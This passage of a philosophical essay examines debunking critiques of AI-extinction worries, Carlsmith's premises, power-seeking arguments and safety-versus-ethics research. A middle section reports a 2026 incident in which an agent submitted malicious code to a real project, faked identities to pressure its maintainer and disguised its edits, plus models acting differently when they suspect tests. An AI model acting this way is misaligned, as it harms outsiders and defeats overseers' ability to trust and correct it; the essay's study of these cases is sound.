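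White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more doubtful that a belief's history counts against it by itself. In his harmless example, he believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and this memory is his reason for the belief as well as its cause. According to Vavova, White thinks the troubling cases are troubling because of disagreement, so Cohen should be bothered that equally capable philosophers reject his view. Vavova replies that the beliefs would still be suspect if a dictator had brainwashed everybody and nobody was left to disagree. The dispute matters less for AI because capable people already disagree about it.

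Srinivasan is more pessimistic about debunking arguments. In the version she thinks best, a belief is not knowledge if the method behind it could easily have produced a false one. But the two sides will describe the method differently. A critic attributes her feminism to a left-wing education, while she attributes it to reflecting on women's experiences, and there may be no neutral way to decide between these descriptions. Someone might similarly describe Jacob Coxon as having absorbed a movement's outlook, or as having spent three years inside AI companies watching their models improve. In a case like this, it may help to know how worried Coxon was before starting work and what changed afterwards.

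Srinivasan's *The Archimedean Urge* (2015) describes a further problem for a sweeping debunker. If we should give up every belief that depends on our upbringing or culture, we should also give up the theory of knowledge that the debunker relies on, since philosophers absorb such theories in much the same way. A critic of AI warnings can avoid this problem by claiming only that a particular group formed a particular belief unreliably. The critic's own beliefs also have a history, and a later section applies the same test to them.

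Still, Srinivasan does not think people should ignore where their beliefs come from. Those who keep a belief despite its accidental origins must suppose that their history was a lucky one. Sometimes this is easy to accept. William Paley, who saw evidence of a designer in nature, died four years before Darwin was born, and we can be fairly confident that Darwin's evidence would have changed his mind. A Christian has much less reason to think that more evidence would convert a Hindu. People who feared AI early may think they were lucky in the way that people born after Darwin were. If so, they should expect well-informed outsiders to agree with them as the evidence accumulates, whatever those outsiders think about posthumans.

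People can check a belief before deciding whether to keep or abandon it. Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief gives people cause for worry but does not justify giving up the belief. They then have a practical reason to address the worry. The researcher with rationalist friends could read the best sceptics, or ask someone outside her circle to look for mistakes in her reasoning.

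### What a critique of AI risk has to show

A genealogical critique criticises an idea on the basis of its origins and what has sustained it. To leave the belief in AI risk without justification, critics must show that the ideology caused the belief, that it would have done so whether or not the belief was true, and that no independent evidence for the belief remains. Showing only the first two can still discredit a group's testimony, as in the numerical example.

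Evidence that worried people belong to a movement does not show that its ideology made them worry. Yudkowsky, for example, was a transhumanist both when he was in a hurry to build superintelligence and after he came to fear it. Transhumanism may explain why he was thinking about superintelligence and why he thought it possible, but not why he went from hope to fear. The ideology seems even less likely to have directly caused the fears of Bill McKibben, who rejects it, though he may have accepted forecasts from people who accept it.

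Even when a critic has proved what caused a belief, that cause may depend on whether the belief is true. Most doctors believe that smoking causes cancer because they learned it in medical school. If smoking were harmless, medical schools would probably have stopped teaching that it causes cancer, so the doctors' training supports their belief. To show that a movement's beliefs don't depend on the truth in this way, a critic could look at how its members behaved when the evidence went against them, whether those with low estimates of the danger left or lost their jobs, and whether its funders would have kept paying an institute that found nothing to worry about.

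A little evidence points the other way. The EA Forum's *Debunking argument*, an entry on effective altruists' discussion site, lists two posts from 2025 that apply this sort of argument to longtermism. A community that publishes such posts at least permits members to question its assumptions. But people can applaud criticism and carry on as before, so it would be stronger evidence if some members had changed their forecasts or moved their money.

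A person's moral failings are not enough to count strongly against their beliefs either. Bostrom's 1996 email was racist, and it may reasonably lead readers to trust his judgement less. But to use it as strong evidence against his argument about badly programmed superintelligence, a critic would have to explain how the same prejudice produced that argument, or why he would have made it even if such machines were safe. Conversely, decent people might form their beliefs about AI unreliably, by repeating what others in their group say.

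Independent evidence can justify even a belief that someone first reached by luck. Korman imagines a teacher who finds that all thirty students enrolled in next term's class are named Sam. It would be an extraordinary coincidence, but the teacher can believe it because the class list is good evidence. Similarly, a movement might have picked AI as its great danger for reasons that had little to do with AI, and experiments might later show that it was right. The next section considers whether such evidence exists and whether the arguments for the danger depend on the movement's values.

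### When the target is a concept

A belief such as "AI will probably kill everyone by 2040" is true or false, but a concept such as "existential risk" is neither, so nobody can refute the concept the way they could refute a forecast. In *Debunking Concepts*, Queloz (2023) argues that critics can debunk either a concept or the beliefs people express with it without debunking the other. Someone might stop using the term "existential risk" because it makes a failure to become posthuman sound like a disaster, and still think that AI could kill everyone. Someone else might find the warnings about AI baseless but still use the term for asteroids.

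Critics of a concept often ask what it does for the people who use it. Srinivasan reads Friedrich Nietzsche's history of morality as mainly concerned with this question. Nietzsche argued that ideals such as humility and kindness arose partly from the resentment of the weak, and that they restrain the few people capable of greatness. He was largely indifferent to whether moral beliefs are true. In her more recent example, the historian Samuel Moyn argues that talk of human rights has helped to legitimise Western interventions and drawn attention away from inequality. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for not having improved the world enough. Srinivasan thinks this misses the point, because Moyn is asking how powerful people use the language of rights, which can be useful to them even if everyone really has those rights.

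The same is true of warnings. A government may be right that terrorists are planning an attack and also use the warning to win an election. A genealogy of "existential risk" could therefore show that the term serves the interests of AI companies even if every factual claim made with it were correct. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list ways the term may benefit the companies: it makes their products seem powerful, gives executives influence over regulation, attracts recruits and encourages investment. But these benefits are not enough to show that the term's function is to serve the companies. As Srinivasan's account of function implies, the critic also has to show that the term's usefulness to them helps explain why it spread or persists.

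Other genealogies count in a concept's favour. Bernard Williams called them "vindicatory", and wrote one for truthfulness. It starts with a simplified community whose members need information from one another, and so have reason to value people who take care to get things right and say what they think. If our own society has the same need, we have a similar reason to value truthfulness. Queloz (2020) defends arguments of this kind against the objections that they commit the genetic fallacy and that the need that gave rise to a practice may since have disappeared.

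One could construct a vindicatory genealogy for existential risk. People usually learn to prevent disasters by suffering them. They improved ships after the *Titanic* and reactors after Chernobyl. After 1945 some scientists realised that weapons might cause a disaster with no survivors to learn from it, so it became useful to have a separate category for dangers that people have to prevent the first time, and it still is. But *How far can genealogies affect the space of reasons?* (2024) warns that vindicatory arguments are ambiguous about what they give us reasons for. This one gives us a reason to have some term for unrecoverable disasters. It does not support counting a permanently non-technological society among them, as Bostrom does, or show how likely any such disaster is.

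Srinivasan uses "worldmaking" for attempts to change the world by changing how people represent it. When campaigners replaced the word "prostitute" with "sex worker", they made it natural to ask whether the law protected these women's rights at work. Bostrom did something similar when he coined "existential risk". The term grouped engineered viruses, asteroids and superintelligence together, so people could ask which was the most dangerous and set up institutes to study them all. His critics can try to redescribe things too. According to Bristow and colleagues' glossary, AI ethics researchers use "existential" more broadly, for risks to the existence of particular people or communities. On that usage, a system that wrongly cut off a sick man's benefits could pose an existential risk to him. Srinivasan stresses that such redescriptions work only if other people take them up, including some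 whose interests they threaten.

### One concept of AI safety, several conceptions

Some critics object not only to the term but to the whole effort to make advanced AI safe, which they think the ideology has tainted. Bristow and colleagues answer with the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a *concept*, a general idea that people can share, such as justice, and a *conception*, a detailed account of what that idea requires. People who agree that justice matters may disagree about whether it requires equal incomes. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the ideas under the TESCREAL label belong to one conception of AI safety, which takes a particular view of AGI's place in history and of whether it is desirable. People can reject that conception and still develop their own account of AI safety.

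They also say that good and bad ideas are often mixed together, and that a field with objectionable origins may develop in valuable ways, or the reverse. In statistics, for example, Galton worked out the idea of correlation while studying heredity. Social scientists now use it to measure discrimination, and they can do so without accepting his views on breeding.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers a different conception, on which research counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. It defends this account against the tendency to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. The account would cover both a biased hiring program and a machine that escapes human control, and it involves no view about posthumans. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds a similar breadth in President Biden's executive order on AI, which put civil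 rights, lost jobs and biosecurity under the heading of safety. The article argues that communities with different ideas of safety can cooperate under a shared word while still disputing its meaning.

Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that Yudkowsky wants different names for two projects now both called "AI safety", "having AIs not kill everyone" and making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. People can see his point without sharing his hopes for the future. An engineer who knows how to correct a biased loan program may have no idea how to stop an AI from copying itself to another computer, and a budget for "safety" could go entirely to either problem. Separate names would also help critics who want to know how much money each project receives.

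The distinction between concept and conception defends the aim of making AI safe, but not everything that researchers do in pursuit of it. Bristow and colleagues do not try to measure how deeply the suspect ideologies have influenced the field, and they note that the critics themselves are unsure how many AI developers hold them. They want researchers to find out which parts of the agenda these ideologies have influenced. The influence is strong in an estimate of how much value humanity would lose by never leaving Earth, but probably slight in a test of whether a model deceives its users.

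## Do the arguments that AI could destroy humanity depend on the contested values?

We can test whether an argument depends on someone's values by writing out its premises and seeing which of them a person with other values could reject. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote out the premises of the case for danger from AI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates them in order to criticise the argument. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on their own plans, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. He also argues that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. His remaining premises are that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, that this will end with humanity losing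 power altogether, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The table puts the argument in plainer words and adds a premise about priorities, which people who issue warnings often take for granted.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build AI far more capable than people | Factual | Progress stalls, or nobody will pay for it |
| It may have goals its makers did not intend | Factual | Training reliably produces the intended goals |
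| Such a system would tend to seek power | Factual | Systems leave power alone even when it would help them |
| People could fail to stop it | Factual | Shutdown and monitoring work on very capable systems |
| The result would be very bad | Evaluative | A moral argument that little of value would be lost |
| Preventing it deserves priority | Both | Another use of the same effort would do more good |

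The premise about unintended goals refers to what the makers want, but whether a system matches their wishes is a question of fact, like whether a builder followed the plans.

Someone who thinks each of the four factual premises is 80% likely, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance of all four at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 50% each the chance is about 6%, and at 20% each it is below 0.2%. Modest disagreements about AI can therefore change the final figure greatly, but the value someone places on future lives doesn't affect it.

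The arguments depend on values when they claim that the result would be very bad. Thorstad mentions several grounds for denying this: that creating extra happy people does not make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, or that our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. The last is a transhumanist idea. Someone who hopes that better minds will succeed us has less reason than Pope Leo to be troubled by the end of humanity, so the value that critics find most objectionable can weaken the case for alarm.

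The claim is also much easier to accept if "the result" is that everyone dies. But Carlsmith's argument ends with people losing power. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who thinks that humanity could lose power in several senses without suffering an existential catastrophe.

### Priorities and delay

People can take a 1% chance of extinction seriously without accepting longtermism. With eight billion people alive today, that means 80 million expected deaths, as many as malaria would cause in more than 130 years at its recent rate of roughly 600,000 a year.

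Whether AI should come ahead of malaria also depends on what money can achieve against each. Suppose a government has $10 billion and could save 2 million lives by spending it on mosquito nets, at $5,000 per life. If it counts only people now alive, spending the money on AI safety does more good only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000. If it also counts 10¹⁶ future lives, the low estimate mentioned earlier, the threshold falls to one in 5 billion. Nobody can measure a research programme's effect on the chance of extinction that finely. In practice, then, a longtermist can fund the programme on a hunch that it helps at all, while someone who counts only the living needs a reason to think it helps noticeably.

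Many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so Thorstad concludes that anyone who doubts the danger has a stronger reason to spend on poverty, health or the climate instead.

Values matter even more to the question of how long to delay superintelligence. Some people expect it to cure most diseases and perhaps ageing, in which case more people would die during a delay. Bostrom's figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, someone who counts only the living should accept a year's delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If it would prevent only one death in a hundred, the threshold falls to 0.007 points. But someone who also counts 10¹⁶ future lives should accept the delay for a reduction of one in 180 million,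 even if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths.

On these figures, longtermists have more reason to be patient. The people with most reason to hurry are those who count only the living and share the transhumanist hope of very long lives. A woman of 45 might expect another 40 years, or another 1,000 if superintelligence goes well. If she simply adds up years, she should prefer building it now to never building it, even if it has a 95% chance of killing her, because 5% of 1,000 years is 50. Few people would take that bet, some because they value the next few decades far more than remote centuries, and others because they care about the children who would die with them. The choice is also seldom between now and never. If ten years of research would cut the danger from 95% to 90%, she should wait even if she only adds up years.

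### Is intelligence a single quantity?

A critic may accept that most of the premises are factual and still suspect that the movements' assumptions shaped them. Describing AI as "far more capable than people" seems to place all minds on one scale, and eugenicists used earlier attempts to rank people on such a scale to support their cause.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the scale for reasons unrelated to eugenics. In October 2026 he exchanged open letters with the blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes the objection in full. Pinker complains that stories of doom treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing superintelligence. He sees an intelligent system instead as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

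Alexander replies that abilities tend to improve together. The AI models that translate best are usually also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either. Alexander says a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores, and that psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Alexander also recalls a 2017 spoof paper that argued machines could never be bigger than people, since a snake is longer than a person but much thinner. Size is ambiguous when we compare a short, fat man with a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both.

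The record supports Alexander. Around 2022, critics pointed out that GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two. Its successors could, and Alexander reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. But the cruise ship is a good comparison only if AI comes to exceed people in every way that matters, which is in dispute. Test scores may also rise together partly because companies work on many abilities at once. And the correlation between scores does not answer Pinker's point about experiments, since even a perfect reasoner would need a laboratory to find out how a new virus spreads.

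Alexander supports the case with *g*, the general factor behind IQ tests. Eugenicists used the same idea about people, so this is unlikely to reassure Gebru and Torres, but anyone can still check whether AI models' scores on different tests rise together.

The argument for danger also doesn't require intelligence to be measured on a single scale. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers could be dangerous even if it couldn't do ordinary tasks like folding laundry. Speed and the wrong instructions were enough to make Wiener's machine dangerous.

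### From useful to catastrophic

The claim that AI would seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same means. Thorstad mainly objects that people use this name for claims of very different strength. It is easy to show that power would help with many goals, harder to show that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and harder still to show that they would pursue it until humanity had permanently lost control, as the argument requires. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

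An agent that always chose whatever produced the most of one thing would have no such scruples. Thorstad notes that many arguments assume AI systems optimise their goals in roughly this way, and that the assumption may not be obvious. Gebru, who thinks the TESCREAL movements all want to maximise some sort of utility, might say that they have imagined a machine that thinks as they do. But economists have long modelled shoppers and firms as maximisers too, so this way of thinking about agents is not peculiar to transhumanists.

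In 2021 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical argument that, for most goals, an agent does better by staying switched on. In a much simplified version, an agent faces four possible outcomes, one in which people shut it down and three that it can reach only by staying on. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 different orders. Shutdown has the highest value in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. If 99 outcomes required staying on instead of three, the agent would do better by staying on in 99% of the orders.

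Thorstad objects that training does not assign goals by shuffling them. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street, and assigns a value of 1 to helping her, −100 to robbing her, −150 to blackmailing her and −500 to murdering her. If these values were shuffled among the four actions, a crime would have the highest value in three-quarters of the results, but he does not help her by luck.

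He also imagines adding a "Dreamland" to the agent's options, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By Turner's method of counting, most agents would go there and stay. Either that is right, and engineers have an easy way to make AI safe, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

These objections seem right about the theorem, but they leave open whether training gives real systems goals that make power attractive. Training often goes wrong in small ways. One program, rewarded for how few dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad doubts that failures like these will grow into catastrophes, because language models understand a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o to suppose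 that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

GPT-4o was already old when the paper appeared in June 2026. The more serious weakness is that Thorstad asked the model a question instead of giving it a task. A test of newer models a month later showed that this difference can matter a lot.

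### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven of them a hacking exercise. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the models' full capabilities.

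In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

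AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that no permitted solution existed, which may have encouraged the agent to look for one that wasn't permitted. But it behaved similarly in some runs with adequate instructions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack for AISI in a simulation without internet access. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When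 the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often answered no, for poor reasons. It cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers keep in their projects, and occasionally the date, 2026, which was correct. All the clearly invalid reasons they catalogued favoured the conclusion that made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, though they knew little about the training and describe their evidence for this as indirect.

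The replays weaken Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o, because Mythos 5 could also give the right moral answer and still carried on with the attack. Five other models showed the same gap between what they answered and what they did, although for three of them the gap almost disappeared when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether anyone would be harmed.

The case is strong evidence that an AI system may pursue a task in ways its makers did not intend. This finding does not depend on any view about posthumans. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. A programmer who receives malicious code can object to it regardless of their views on space colonisation.

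AISI's test is weaker evidence that AI seeks power. Mythos 5 acquired false identities and tried to gain a foothold in someone else's project because doing so was useful for the task, which is a modest form of instrumental convergence. Nothing AISI reported suggests an interest in power beyond the exercise, and no agent tried to break out of the secure environment that separated the test from AISI's other systems. Mythos 5 also did not behave much like an ideal maximiser, since its answers and actions kept contradicting each other. This is only mildly reassuring, because an inconsistent agent can still do harm.

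How often such things happen depends heavily on the circumstances. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in about a fifth of its runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which excludes the AISI case, describes a search through roughly 481 million of the company's transcripts. The search found no other incidents as severe as the four Anthropic already knew about, which all occurred in cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

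OpenAI has also disclosed cases, including one in which an unreleased model rewrote the summaries guiding its own work in order to "disregard its normal constraints". ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that such reports do not show how often its models are misaligned.

### Can people fix or stop it in time?

Even if AI systems sometimes pursue the wrong goals, people might correct them before they become powerful enough to do lasting damage. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that cars and aircraft became safer because engineers built them, watched them fail and improved them. They are replying to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect AI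 to jump suddenly from harmless to unstoppable. They expect a middle stage in which AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but could not easily conquer the world, and in which people can notice and correct problems.

They also complain that the book relies on parables and makes no predictions that anyone could test on existing models, and that the bad behaviour seen so far is rare and recognisably human. An AI that behaves well could be hiding harmful plans, but they argue that nobody should believe this without evidence. Barnett and colleagues published this on the blog of their AI company, Mechanize. They have an interest in the answer, because the company's critics say that its work will destroy the world.

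The 2026 tests provide some of the data their argument lacked. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate rose across three OpenAI models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less in three later models.

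That fall is what Barnett and colleagues would predict if developers were learning from their mistakes. But the later Anthropic models' reasoning was also much more likely to mention that they might be in an alignment test, so they may simply behave better when they detect a possible test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also doubtful, because its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and it might act differently if it treated the results as real.

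When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason given in their recorded reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account. More capable models would overcome some of these obstacles. Improving models through trial and error is therefore a real possibility, but it requires tests that models cannot recognise.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers the simpler reply that people can always intervene. Pinker once suggested dealing with a doomsday computer by not building one. Others have pointed out that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, or that someone could switch it off.

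Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would refuse to build a dangerous AI model. People would first have to recognise that the model was dangerous, and competing companies would then have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. (Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the institute.) This reply is about how companies behave, so someone with no hopes for the distant future can assess it as well as anyone else.

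Their argument that people couldn't switch off a superintelligence is less convincing. They define a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, and infer that it would find its own resources, copy itself to other computers and talk people out of stopping it. That would be hard to dispute if such a mind existed. But this argument does depend on treating intelligence as a single scale, because the definition assumes all these abilities at once. An AI that was superb at hacking and poor at persuasion might still depend on people for power and spare parts. In the GitHub case, a human reviewer did stop the attack, although AISI thought the margin was narrow in several instances and depended on people's vigilance.

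Swoboda and colleagues also discuss the argument that society need only guard against human failings, such as recklessness and malice, and not worry about AI takeovers. They reply that this argument becomes trivial if every mistake in building AI counts as a human failing, and that preventing the relevant mistakes may require studying takeovers. Human malice could also lead to disaster even if AI had no unintended goals and was not superintelligent. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Showing that people could kill everyone in this way would take much more evidence, but that evidence would concern toxicology, manufacturing and defence, not the value of a posthuman future.

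The most popular objection they examine is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This doesn't dispute the factual premises, and it might be a reason to talk about something else even if the danger were real. They find little support for the objection, noting for instance that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

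### Where Torres stands

Torres, who rejects the posthuman future more firmly than most people in this dispute, judged predictions of extinction poorly supported in the 2023 Truthdig essay. In the 2025 article on extinction, Torres still doubts that superintelligence would kill everyone. A transhumanist could share these doubts, because they concern the factual premises, above all those about what AI could do and whether people could stop it.

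Torres still thinks that such a catastrophe would be terrible, and supports a moratorium. *AI Safety, Explained* calls a ban on the dangerous technologies, like the one Bill Joy proposed in 2000, "the most obvious option", and says that Torres's opponents found it unacceptable because they would have to give up their utopia.

Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring great benefits has to weigh each year of delay against the lives the technology might have saved. Torres expects no such benefits, so for Torres even a small chance of disaster is reason enough to wait indefinitely. This helps to explain how someone can doubt the danger and still want to stop development.

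Torres also fears a kind of extinction that Carlsmith's argument leaves out, in which the machines do exactly what their makers want and posthumans replace us. Whether that would be the end of humanity or its continuation depends on the contested values.

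## Does the vocabulary change what gets studied, funded and regulated?

Critics such as Emily Bender think that talk of human extinction has drawn attention away from the harms AI is already doing, which could be true even if the arguments about extinction are sound. The same complaint can be made about research, funding and regulation. It is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it. To support it, a critic has to show that interest in catastrophic risk has grown, that other concerns have lost attention or resources, and that the vocabulary caused the shift rather than the arrival of much more capable AI.

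### What researchers publish

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. It used a language model to sort the papers by subject. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers in number.

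Silva and Oduro tested an idea from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. They reasoned that if safety research does the same, it will classify harm to Black people as "bias" and reserve "catastrophe" for dangers that would also affect white bourgeois men. The table gives some of their results for all six years.

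| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Rely on automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Study human participants | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention race | 8 papers | 442 papers |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | None | 77 papers |

Six of the eight safety papers that mentioned race did so only because it was a feature of a dataset.

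Silva and Oduro told the language model to classify papers as safety research if they were about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They defined ethics as research on the harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Work on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. The model would therefore usually classify a study of racist chatbots as ethics, which would exclude it from the count of safety papers that discuss race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, and say they chose a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it in their safety policies.

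The gap between 11% and 78% is also partly due to the definitions. A paper counts as an ethics paper because it deals with harm to people. The coding rules also excluded catastrophic risk on its own from "harm to people", so a paper about preventing AI from killing everyone could be recorded as mentioning no such harm.

Two other results depend less on how the model sorted the papers. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. Some of this work found that safety measures themselves do harm. For example, filters for abusive language can penalise people who write in African American English. Such a filter fails as a safety measure, yet the researchers who reported these failures presented them as a matter of ethics. This is the best evidence in the study that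 the division between the fields keeps safety researchers from learning something they ought to know.

It is less clear that ideas about existential risk created the boundary. Silva and Oduro follow Gebru and Torres in blaming the field's intellectual roots, but they coded race only in safety and ethics papers, so they cannot say whether safety researchers ignore race more than people who work on, for example, faster training or image recognition. If all technical researchers ignore it, the explanation must be broader than longtermism.

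The safety papers were also seldom about catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about AI that schemes, dangerous capabilities, ways of controlling untrustworthy systems, or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about understanding how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. A company selling a chatbot would want much of this research even if nobody there was worried about extinction. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT created a large market for such products. The study left out workshops, preprints and company reports, so it may understate how much work is done on catastrophic risks.

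Ethics research grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and its share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69, slightly faster than the conferences grew. Ethics research might have grown even faster if safety had not become so popular, but these figures cannot show whether it would have.

### Separate communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that safety and ethics researchers work mostly with their own side, as might be expected if talk of extinction had divided them into camps. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers. About 83% of the collaborations were between authors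 in the same category.

They then shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors at random to see how much separation would arise by chance. In the real network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. The separation is therefore real, but moderate by this measure.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields extremely fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels, so it mostly reflects a few people in the network having a great many co-authors.

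Roytburg and Miller define safety much more broadly than Silva and Oduro do, including work on making systems robust to unusual inputs and proving that software meets its specification. When Silva and Oduro compared the two studies, their method classified only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. Much of the divide therefore seems to be between engineers and people who study society, and it would probably exist without Bostrom. Separation between fields isn't necessarily harmful, but it can be when a problem involves both, as the dialect filters do. Cardiologists seldom write papers with dermatologists, for example, and patients don't suffer for it unless a disease affects both the heart and the skin.

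*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct account of how ideas about existential risk influence research. It describes an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and examines four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who wonders about the ethics of AI and joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She decides to devote her career to reducing the risks, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the same community is influencing how companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI.

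Funding made this path easier to follow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for organisations, research and media projects that strengthened the community, before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. A prize competition can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because whoever sets the question decides what kind of work can win.

The imaginary student shows how vocabulary could change what someone studies. She began with a general interest in ethics, and the group gave her a particular problem, colleagues and a career. But nobody knows what she would have done otherwise. She might have investigated biased hiring software or worked on advertising.

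Drawing on the study by Ahmed and colleagues, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which could lead to a monoculture in which everyone makes the same mistakes. It recommends that researchers publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can challenge them.

*AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that philanthropy aimed at extreme risks is unusually focused on technical problems, such as making models easier to understand, rather than social ones. Researchers who want this money therefore have a reason to propose technical work. But research on social harms didn't necessarily lose the same amount. The largest funder in the field also gave heavily to global health, so the money for one of its AI grants might otherwise have gone there.

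### Does one worry crowd out another?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) directly tested the claim that extinction talk distracts people from present harms. In total, 10,800 people took part in three online experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

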